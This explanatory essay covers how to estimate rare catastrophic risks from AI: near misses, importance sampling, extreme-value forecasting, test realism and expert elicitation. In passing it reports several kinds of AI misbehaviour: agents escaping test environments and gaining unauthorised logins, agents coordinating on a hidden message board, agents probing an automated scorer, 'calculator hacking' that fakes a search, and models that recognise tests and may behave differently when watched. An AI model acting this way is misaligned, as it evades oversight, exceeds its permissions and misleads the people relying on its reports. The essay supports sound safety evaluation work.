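Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed in 1931 that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers later drew these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

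Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are not available. They also argue that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. For example, BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. The explosion happened after a tower overfilled with flammable liquid, and efforts to prevent falls and cuts had done little to reduce that risk.

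This objection is strong against treating all mishaps as warnings of disaster, but much weaker against the NRC's programme, which counts only events that could lead to core damage and scores each by what else would have to fail. The NRC's list includes an event at Davis-Besse in September 1977, when a pressure-relief valve stuck open. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and that reactor's core partly melted. The NRC scored the Davis-Besse event at about 1 in 1,000, but only later, because the programme did not yet exist when the event occurred.

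For the hypothetical break-in, the developer should therefore count agents that leave the test environment or obtain logins they shouldn't have. Chatbots may give customers wrong answers far more often, but making them more accurate would do little to keep an agent out of another company's backups.

Even a record of relevant near misses can omit a route to disaster. An attacker who steals a copy of the model and runs it elsewhere would bypass the developer's monitoring, so a long record of incidents stopped by that monitoring would provide no evidence about the danger from theft.

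### Why people find near misses reassuring

The other objection is about how people interpret the evidence. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that managers treat a near miss as a success and therefore feel safer, even when chance prevented the failure. In one of their experiments, all the participants received data on failures, but only some also read about earlier near misses. Reading about the near misses made people more willing to take the risk.

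In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) later examined when near misses make people complacent. They asked people about a house in the path of a hurricane, a cruise that a hurricane might disrupt, and an oil rig facing a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. The wording of an incident report may therefore affect what its readers do. For example, readers may take more precautions after reading "only monitoring stopped the agent" than after reading "monitoring stopped the agent", though both can describe the same event.

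It is partly reasonable to feel reassured by a successful stop, because it is evidence that the safeguard works, but it is also evidence that the safeguard was needed. Suppose the developer expected one unauthorised entry every ten years, and had estimated the 0.3 chance of monitoring missing an entry from ten drills in which it missed three intruders. After three years with no entries, the developer's estimate (calculated with the same type of prior as before) would be 1/13, or 0.077 entries a year. With one entry, it would be 2/13, or 0.154. If monitoring caught that entry, the estimated chance of its missing the next one would fall only from 3/10 to 3/11, or about 0.27. Because the estimated rate of entries doubles while the estimated chance of a miss falls by about a tenth, the developer should estimate its risk as about 80% higher than if there had been no entry. One successful stop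 is not a good reason to trust the monitoring, though a hundred in a row would be.

*Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) describes research on airlines between 1990 and 2007, which found that they learned from near misses when these were of a recognised type that was known to have caused accidents. The agents' messages at OpenAI in May probably met neither condition. A team noticed them, but the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board or what the agents were using it for. OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot". Other developers could make the next near miss easier to recognise by agreeing in advance to report any unauthorised contact between agents, or with the internet, as a near miss even if it causes no damage.

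## Testing an AI system for failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test queries before release and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If users then send a billion queries a day, that rate would produce 300,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure, which is as many queries as users send in three days.

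Measuring a failure rate takes even more tests than setting an upper bound on it. After n tests, the standard error of a measured rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring a true rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs.

### The limit that software engineers reached

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some safety-critical software needed a failure rate below one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing would take three billion hours without a failure. That is more than 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand computers.

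NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods could not establish the reliability such software needs. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, also needed far too much testing. Running several separately written programs together does not avoid the problem. This helps most if the programs fail independently, and to check that, testers would have to observe how often they fail at the same time, which is even rarer than one program failing.

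Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the same difficulty that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the requirement of one failure in a billion hours had prompted the earlier paper. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also accepts that statistical testing can almost never demonstrate such reliability.

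Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American self-driving cars covered more than half that distance in 2025, though those miles were split among several companies' systems.

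### Making failures common and correcting for it

In **importance sampling**, a tester creates conditions in which failures are more common, then corrects for how unusual those conditions are. Suppose one in 1,000 of a developer's test environments has an accidental internet connection (all figures here are invented). The developer could leave a connection open on purpose in 1,000 runs. If the agent escapes in 20 of them, its escape rate with a connection is 2%, and 2% × 1/1,000 gives an estimated one escape in 50,000 ordinary runs. A thousand ordinary runs would have had a 98% chance of producing no escapes.

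The general formula is

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where k is the number of tests and h(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ended in failure and 0 if it did not. The last part is a weight: the probability of that test case in normal use, p, divided by its probability under the altered conditions, q. Each of the 20 escapes has a weight of 1/1,000.

The estimate is correct on average only if the altered tests can produce every failure that normal use can. The developer's 1,000 runs would never reveal that an agent can escape a properly closed environment, so the developer should include some ordinary runs too. It would also have to inspect its environments to check whether 1 in 1,000 is the right figure.

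With language models, chance also affects the answers, because the same query can produce a different answer each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They compared one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 answers drawn at random.

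| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal state, which weakened its tendency to refuse. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute force, and its results generally agreed with those from brute force. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

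Brute force could confirm only the larger estimates. Some were as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low to check with 10,000 answers. The method also requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which developers have but most outsiders do not. Angell and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models answering single questions, and they used another AI model to judge which answers were harmful.

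They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. When a user asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance was about 1 in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

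Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to the queries instead of the answers. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that errors clustered on a few values. On one problem, the model gpt-oss-20b made about 82% of its errors when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their program learned which values caused errors, tested those more often and corrected for the uneven sampling. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling. But the program needs some errors to learn where they cluster, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem in which errors were too rare to detect. A developer whose agents have never escaped would likewise have no escapes for the program to learn from.

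Making a model fail more often without changing how it fails is also hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to show a rare behaviour more often, in the same forms it takes in the original model. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting examples of the behaviour from the original model and training on them, and that baseline is little help when nobody has any examples.

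### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Testers can also work toward a rare failure in stages. Suppose a tester runs 200 prompts, keeps the worst 20 and makes 200 variations on them that are all at least as bad. The worst 20 of those represent the worst tenth of the worst tenth, or the worst 1 in 100 of the original range of prompts. After four rounds and 800 runs, the tester is examining the worst 1 in 10,000.

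Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this technique to estimate how often 12 models give extremely long answers, which waste computing power. They needed as few as 200 runs, and they could include two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because they only had to send prompts and read the replies. But their prompts were artificial strings of words and word fragments. They present the probabilities as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of what happens in real use.

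The technique works only if some results are measurably closer to failure than others. Length is one such measure. For the invented break-in, the developer could score how far each agent got, as it did for near misses. But if an agent behaved perfectly until it suddenly deleted the backups, the developer would have no intermediate steps to score.

### Forecasting from the highest probabilities in a small test

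A model can pass every test and still have come closer to failing on some queries than on others. **Extreme-value forecasting** uses those differences. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability p that each test query would produce a harmful answer, then estimated how high the worst p would be among many more queries. Their method has five steps:

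1. Measure p for every test query, even if it is tiny.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to n queries. The highest score should be near the one that only 1 query in n exceeds, so ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back to a probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

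The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the last two come from extending the line through the first two.

| Number of queries | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
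|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

With one answer per query, the 1,000-query test would probably have shown no harmful answers. But the worst query among 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about once in every 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

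The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a typical factor of 3,000 or more to produce that average. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which behaviours to investigate, but would need to allow a wide margin before treating a low forecast as reassuring.

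*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, with an average error of a factor of about 20. The paper also forecast how often a model would choose the bad option in multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average. In most of the chemical and biological tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions.

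The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but nobody has checked it that far.

Angell and colleagues combined the two methods, using importance sampling to measure each p. They estimated risks on 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and reliably predicted the worst risk in the other 70%. This was an easy test, because the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

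### Estimating from a model's internals

Sometimes no search will find the query that causes a failure. For example, an agent might misbehave only when it reads one particular 20-character code. A tester would almost certainly never type that code, but whatever makes the agent respond to it must be somewhere in its weights.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, study how to use such internal information. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defined **low-probability estimation** as the problem of estimating, from a model and an exact description of its range of inputs, the chance of an output too rare to find by random sampling. On small language models, the paper compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the output, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal calculations. Both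 beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

One of the internal methods records the model's state just before it outputs a word, across many inputs. It splits each state into the part that makes the rare word more likely and everything else, then recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the word even though no input did. The estimate of the word's probability is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

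In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs. They used models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial ones. The rare outputs were single words or word fragments with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton had measured these probabilities by running about four billion random inputs. Searches for inputs that produce the rare output often found none, which gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves towards the rare output in steps through the model's internal states, gave estimates that were closer on average but varied more.

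The best method depended on how errors were penalised. When Parulekar and Liu penalised high and low estimates about equally, their own method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily, recombination did best. Someone checking for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination because it tends to overestimate, but should not treat its estimates as averages.

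Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, went further and ran no inputs. They calculated how the average, the spread and finer features of the inputs' distribution change at each layer of a network, just as someone can work out the chance of rolling a total of 12 without throwing any dice. For networks with four hidden layers, this was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. However, the networks were simple and untrained, with random weights. The result is promising for the long term, but developers cannot yet use it to estimate the chance of a break-in by an agent.

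### When the model or its use changes

All these estimates apply only to the model version and range of inputs tested. If the developer updates the model, the 10,000 clean tests no longer apply directly, although they may still be informative if the new version is similar. Inputs also change as users change, and an attacker will deliberately look for queries that testers did not try.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests at OpenAI more like real use. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Before looking at GPT-5.4's results in real use, they forecast how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Across these forecasts and others made in hindsight for two earlier models, predicted and actual rates were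 strongly correlated (0.91).

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Old evidence can therefore remain useful after an update. Forecasts were most needed for the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, and the simulation beat the old rates on eight of them.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

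A simulation can miss rare failures even if it reproduces real use perfectly. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Such a simulation has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

### When a model can recognise a test

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the tests it recognises will not reveal how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose such a model recognises 99% of its tests. If it passes 10,000 tests, only the 100 it did not recognise provide evidence about real use, so the ceiling on its failure rate is 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000.

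To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of these judgements. The model can therefore recognise tests when asked, but this doesn't show that it was considering whether it was being tested while taking them. GPT-5.2's written reasoning sometimes mentioned being tested, in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of tests for misbehaviour and in 0.018% of real conversations.

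A model could also behave worse because it recognises that it is being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, which they would have had no reason to do outside a test. The failure rate measured in such a test could be higher than the rate in ordinary use, just as it could be lower if a model behaves well because it is being tested.

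Replaying real conversations makes tests much harder for a model to recognise. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of test recognition, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Agents are harder to test this way because they act on outside systems, and running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate those systems' replies, using copies of the original code and records of earlier runs. When a third model was shown a real run and an imitation and asked to pick the real one, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But the records help less when a new agent does something its predecessor never did, such as entering another company's network.

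## Asking experts for probabilities

The developer in the invented case cannot run a test that ends in a real billion-dollar loss, so it may have to ask specialists how likely one is. People already make such judgements about AI in public, usually as a single number. In autumn 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026), who quotes both men in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the usual way to hold forecasters to account is to set a deadline and wait, which is little use for forecasts of human extinction.

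**Expert elicitation** is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. It can ensure that all the specialists answer the same question and give reasons, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody has.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed how researchers estimate the chance of human extinction and similar disasters. Of 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on AI. The review recommends wider use of structured procedures, of which the best known is the **Delphi** method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s:

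1. Each expert answers alone and explains the answer.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. Experts with extreme answers must justify them.
3. The experts revise their answers if they wish, and the facilitator may run further rounds.
4. The facilitator combines the final answers.

When experts give estimates anonymously over several rounds, a junior researcher can more easily contradict a famous one. But answers can still converge because people dislike standing out, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

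In the **IDEA** protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts study the question, argue about it directly with one another, and then privately give final estimates, which the organisers combine. The protocol does not aim for consensus. Open argument exposes misunderstandings sooner than anonymous notes do, but it can also push people into opposing camps.

**Cooke's method** weights experts' judgements by how well they answer calibration questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Suppose two security specialists each give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answers to ten such questions (an invented example). The first specialist's ranges contain nine of the answers, and the second's contain five. Someone whose 90% ranges really contained the answer 90% of the time would get five or fewer right only about once in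 600 attempts, so the second specialist gets little or no weight on the question that matters. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can include the right answer by giving a very wide range.

How an interviewer words the questions can matter as much as the procedure. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They disputed that it could ever happen. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why not, then asked what properties such a disease would need. Afterwards only one specialist still called it impossible, and that specialist now explained why, saying that public health measures would always stop it in time. The questioning produced better explanations, but it may also have raised the specialists' probability estimates, as detailed scenarios often do.

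### Whether weighting helps

According to Beard and colleagues, multiple studies have found Cooke's weighting more accurate than a simple average. The Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting experiment, likewise got its most accurate predictions by giving more weight to people with better records. To test weights fairly, researchers have to set them using one group of questions and score them on another, because weights chosen to fit known answers will always look good on those answers.

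Weighting experts by how well they answer test questions is of doubtful benefit for unprecedented disasters, and Beard and colleagues rate it no better overall than an ordinary survey. For example, the developer could ask its specialists how long companies took to notice last year's intrusions. The answers would show who knows a lot about ordinary intrusions, but a specialist could answer well and still have no idea how often an intrusion causes a $1 billion loss.

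Other ways of weighting experts' answers also have problems. Experts' ratings of each other are often uninformative. Researchers studying sea-level rise asked experts the same question two years apart to see whose answers were stable, but an expert may change her answer because she was guessing or because she has learned something.

### Two panels and two meanings of catastrophe

Two recent groups of experts seem to disagree enormously about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (IDM, 2026) names university groups as the organisers, and the study is often called the MIT study after them. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030.

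The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| | MIT Delphi study | Forecasting Research Institute panel |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable damage to such things as democracy or privacy | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years |
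| What experts assessed | Each of 24 risks separately | AI as a whole |
| How they answered | Divided 100 points among five levels of harm | Gave a probability |
| Figure reported | Mean | Median |
| Result for 2030 | 18 risks at 10% or more; highest 21.5% | 0.3% |

The highest figure in the Delphi study is about 72 times the panel's 0.3%. Much of the gap comes from differences in definitions, because 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people.

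The panel's other answers give a rough idea of how much. In the same survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15.5% by 2031, roughly 50 times the panel's figure for the larger catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi study's 21.5% is only about 1.4 times as high as this 15.5%.

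This calculation is approximate. Fifty deaths is a far easier threshold to meet than a million, which exaggerates the effect of the definition, but the Delphi study also counted damage to democracy and privacy, which works in the opposite direction. The 21.5% figure is for one risk, "dangerous capabilities", and the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the 24 risks must be at least as high. If 18 of them each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, and they did not estimate a combined figure. If we take 15.5% as the panel's answer to the Delphi question, the remaining gap is at most a factor of about 6.5, because no probability can exceed 100%.

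Much of the difference between estimates could come from reporting a mean instead of a median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives both figures for an earlier survey of 1,321 AI researchers about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

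The format of the Delphi question probably raised the numbers too. People who divide points among listed categories tend towards an even split, which here would put 20% on "catastrophic". An expert who thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.3% would have had to assign it 0.3 of a point. The estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, even when experts assumed that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

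The money threshold is also lower than it seems if losses add up over five years, because a risk causing $20 billion in losses a year would reach $100 billion without any single disaster. For comparison, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, including crimes that didn't involve AI. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year.

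The samples differ as well. The Delphi team invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part, along with others who volunteered. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may worry more than their peers. How much this matters is unclear, because experts are not always the most pessimistic group. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, gave a 70% probability to the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public.

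The difference in how the studies define a catastrophe therefore seems to explain most of the gap. The evidence is not enough to tell how much of the rest comes from format, statistics or samples. The hypothetical break-in would not count as a catastrophe in either study, because its $1.1 billion in damage is far below both thresholds. A developer therefore could not use either figure as the probability of that break-in.

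Experts' estimates also depend on how fast they assume AI will progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to assume slow progress, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 fell to 0.08%. It rose to 1% when they assumed that, by 2030, AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

### The 2022 tournament

The estimates of 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI came from a forecasting tournament called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters also disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, with medians of 12% and 2.1%. Both groups answered the same question, so the sixfold gap must come from differences between the forecasters.

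The Forecasting Research Institute announced its first check of the tournament's accuracy in September 2025, using questions whose answers were by then known; the forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored yet. Both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. This is only weak evidence that the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk were too low, because someone who misjudges the speed of AI progress can still be right about whether it ends in disaster.

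More discussion has not closed the gap between estimates. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

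### Combining numbers that are far apart

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes a similar pair of estimates: 0.001 from sceptics and 0.25 from a concerned group. Someone who wants a single number could take the ordinary average:

(0.001 + 0.25) / 2 ≈ 0.126

Or she could convert each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), take the geometric mean and convert back:

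√(0.001001 × 0.3333) ≈ 0.0183, which is a probability of about 0.018

The first answer is seven times the second, though the experts have said exactly the same thing in both cases.

The ordinary average is correct if one group is right and the decision-maker has no idea which. The same reasoning gave 5.05% for a yearly risk equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both numbers are imperfect readings of the same evidence. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, it also doubles their geometric mean, but it generally doesn't double the odds implied by the ordinary average.

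However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to estimates close to zero. If the sceptics changed their answer from one in a thousand to one in a million, the ordinary average would fall only from 12.6% to 12.5%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.8% to 0.06%. An assessor should report the separate answers along with any pooled figure, so that readers can see how much the pooled figure depends on the pooling rule.

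Extreme answers have little effect on a median, but Beard and colleagues point out that the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. For example, three experts might put the chance of superintelligent AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1%, 50% and 10%. The medians, 50% and 10%, multiply to 5%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 0.9%, 25% and 1%, so their median chance of extinction is 1%. The 15.5% calculated earlier from two medians could be wrong for the same reason.

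### Forecasts by language models

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts by AI. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median answer of four leading language models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. It uses nearly the same definition of catastrophe as the human panel.

| AI catastrophe by | Human experts, May–June 2026 | AIRO, September 10, 2026 |
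|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. By October, Harford was reporting an AIRO figure of less than 5%. A change of that size within weeks might reflect news, a different set of models or chance, so small changes deserve little attention.

The main argument for trusting AIRO is that language models have become very good forecasters. In July 2026, one model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark. In September, two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. These results are good evidence of skill on questions that contest organisers can soon settle, which excludes questions about catastrophes in 2050.

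The evidence is weaker still for conditional forecasts, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions a test by the institute, about a year earlier, in which models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AIRO includes conditional forecasts that assume faster AI progress than each model predicted, and under that assumption the models' estimates for 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. Newer models may do better on conditional questions, but the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought these models still did worse than top superforecasters.

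AIRO also covers smaller harms, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and Harford mentions thresholds as low as a billion pounds or a thousand lives. He sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and perhaps learn something about larger ones. Several years of accurate forecasts of billion-pound losses would be the best support AIRO could have, but they would be little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe with a different cause.

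Agreement between models adds less support than it seems to. Kauk put the AI researchers' survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that they are probably echoing their training data, including published polls, so their answers are far from independent. The question also had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, so the 10% median is not comparable with AIRO's figures.

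### Why skill at common events may not carry over

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events she calls 30% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. A few hundred forecasts are enough to check this. Checking her one-in-a-thousand forecasts would take thousands of them, and even then only a handful of the events would happen. Forecasting contests therefore reward skill at middling probabilities, while large errors at very low probabilities barely affect the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor showed this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. Yet a forecaster who never went below 1% would overstate a one-in-10,000 chance of the invented break-in a hundredfold.

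Very small estimates also depend on the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong. Suppose a specialist calculates that the yearly chance of the break-in is one in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that she has overlooked something that makes it one in ten (invented figures). That possibility alone adds one in 1,000 to the yearly chance, a hundred times her calculated answer. The same 1% chance of a mistake would barely change a forecast of 40%.

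Superforecasters' past success may also come from a different kind of question. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, organisers mostly chose superforecasters for their accuracy in geopolitical tournaments. Beard and colleagues add that superforecasters' advantage shrank markedly on questions more than a year ahead, though this may only show that distant events are hard for everyone to predict. The experts on the institute's panel may know more about AI, but they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which covered many questions.

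Experts may estimate how much a risk would change more reliably than they estimate its size. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several stated abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If both estimates were ten times too high, the fivefold increase would still be right. But experts may also misjudge how much a new ability would raise the risk, in which case the ratio would be wrong too.

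### Recording ignorance separately

Lohn thinks that a single probability hides what experts don't know. He gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and has to estimate the chance of a star on the next roll.

- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable **probability** is 1/3.
- Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6. Lohn calls this **Belief**.
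- Two sides definitely have no star, but the other four might, so the **Plausibility** of a star is 4/6.

Lohn proposes recording three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N).

The same probability can correspond to very different states of knowledge. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost total ignorance. Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second.

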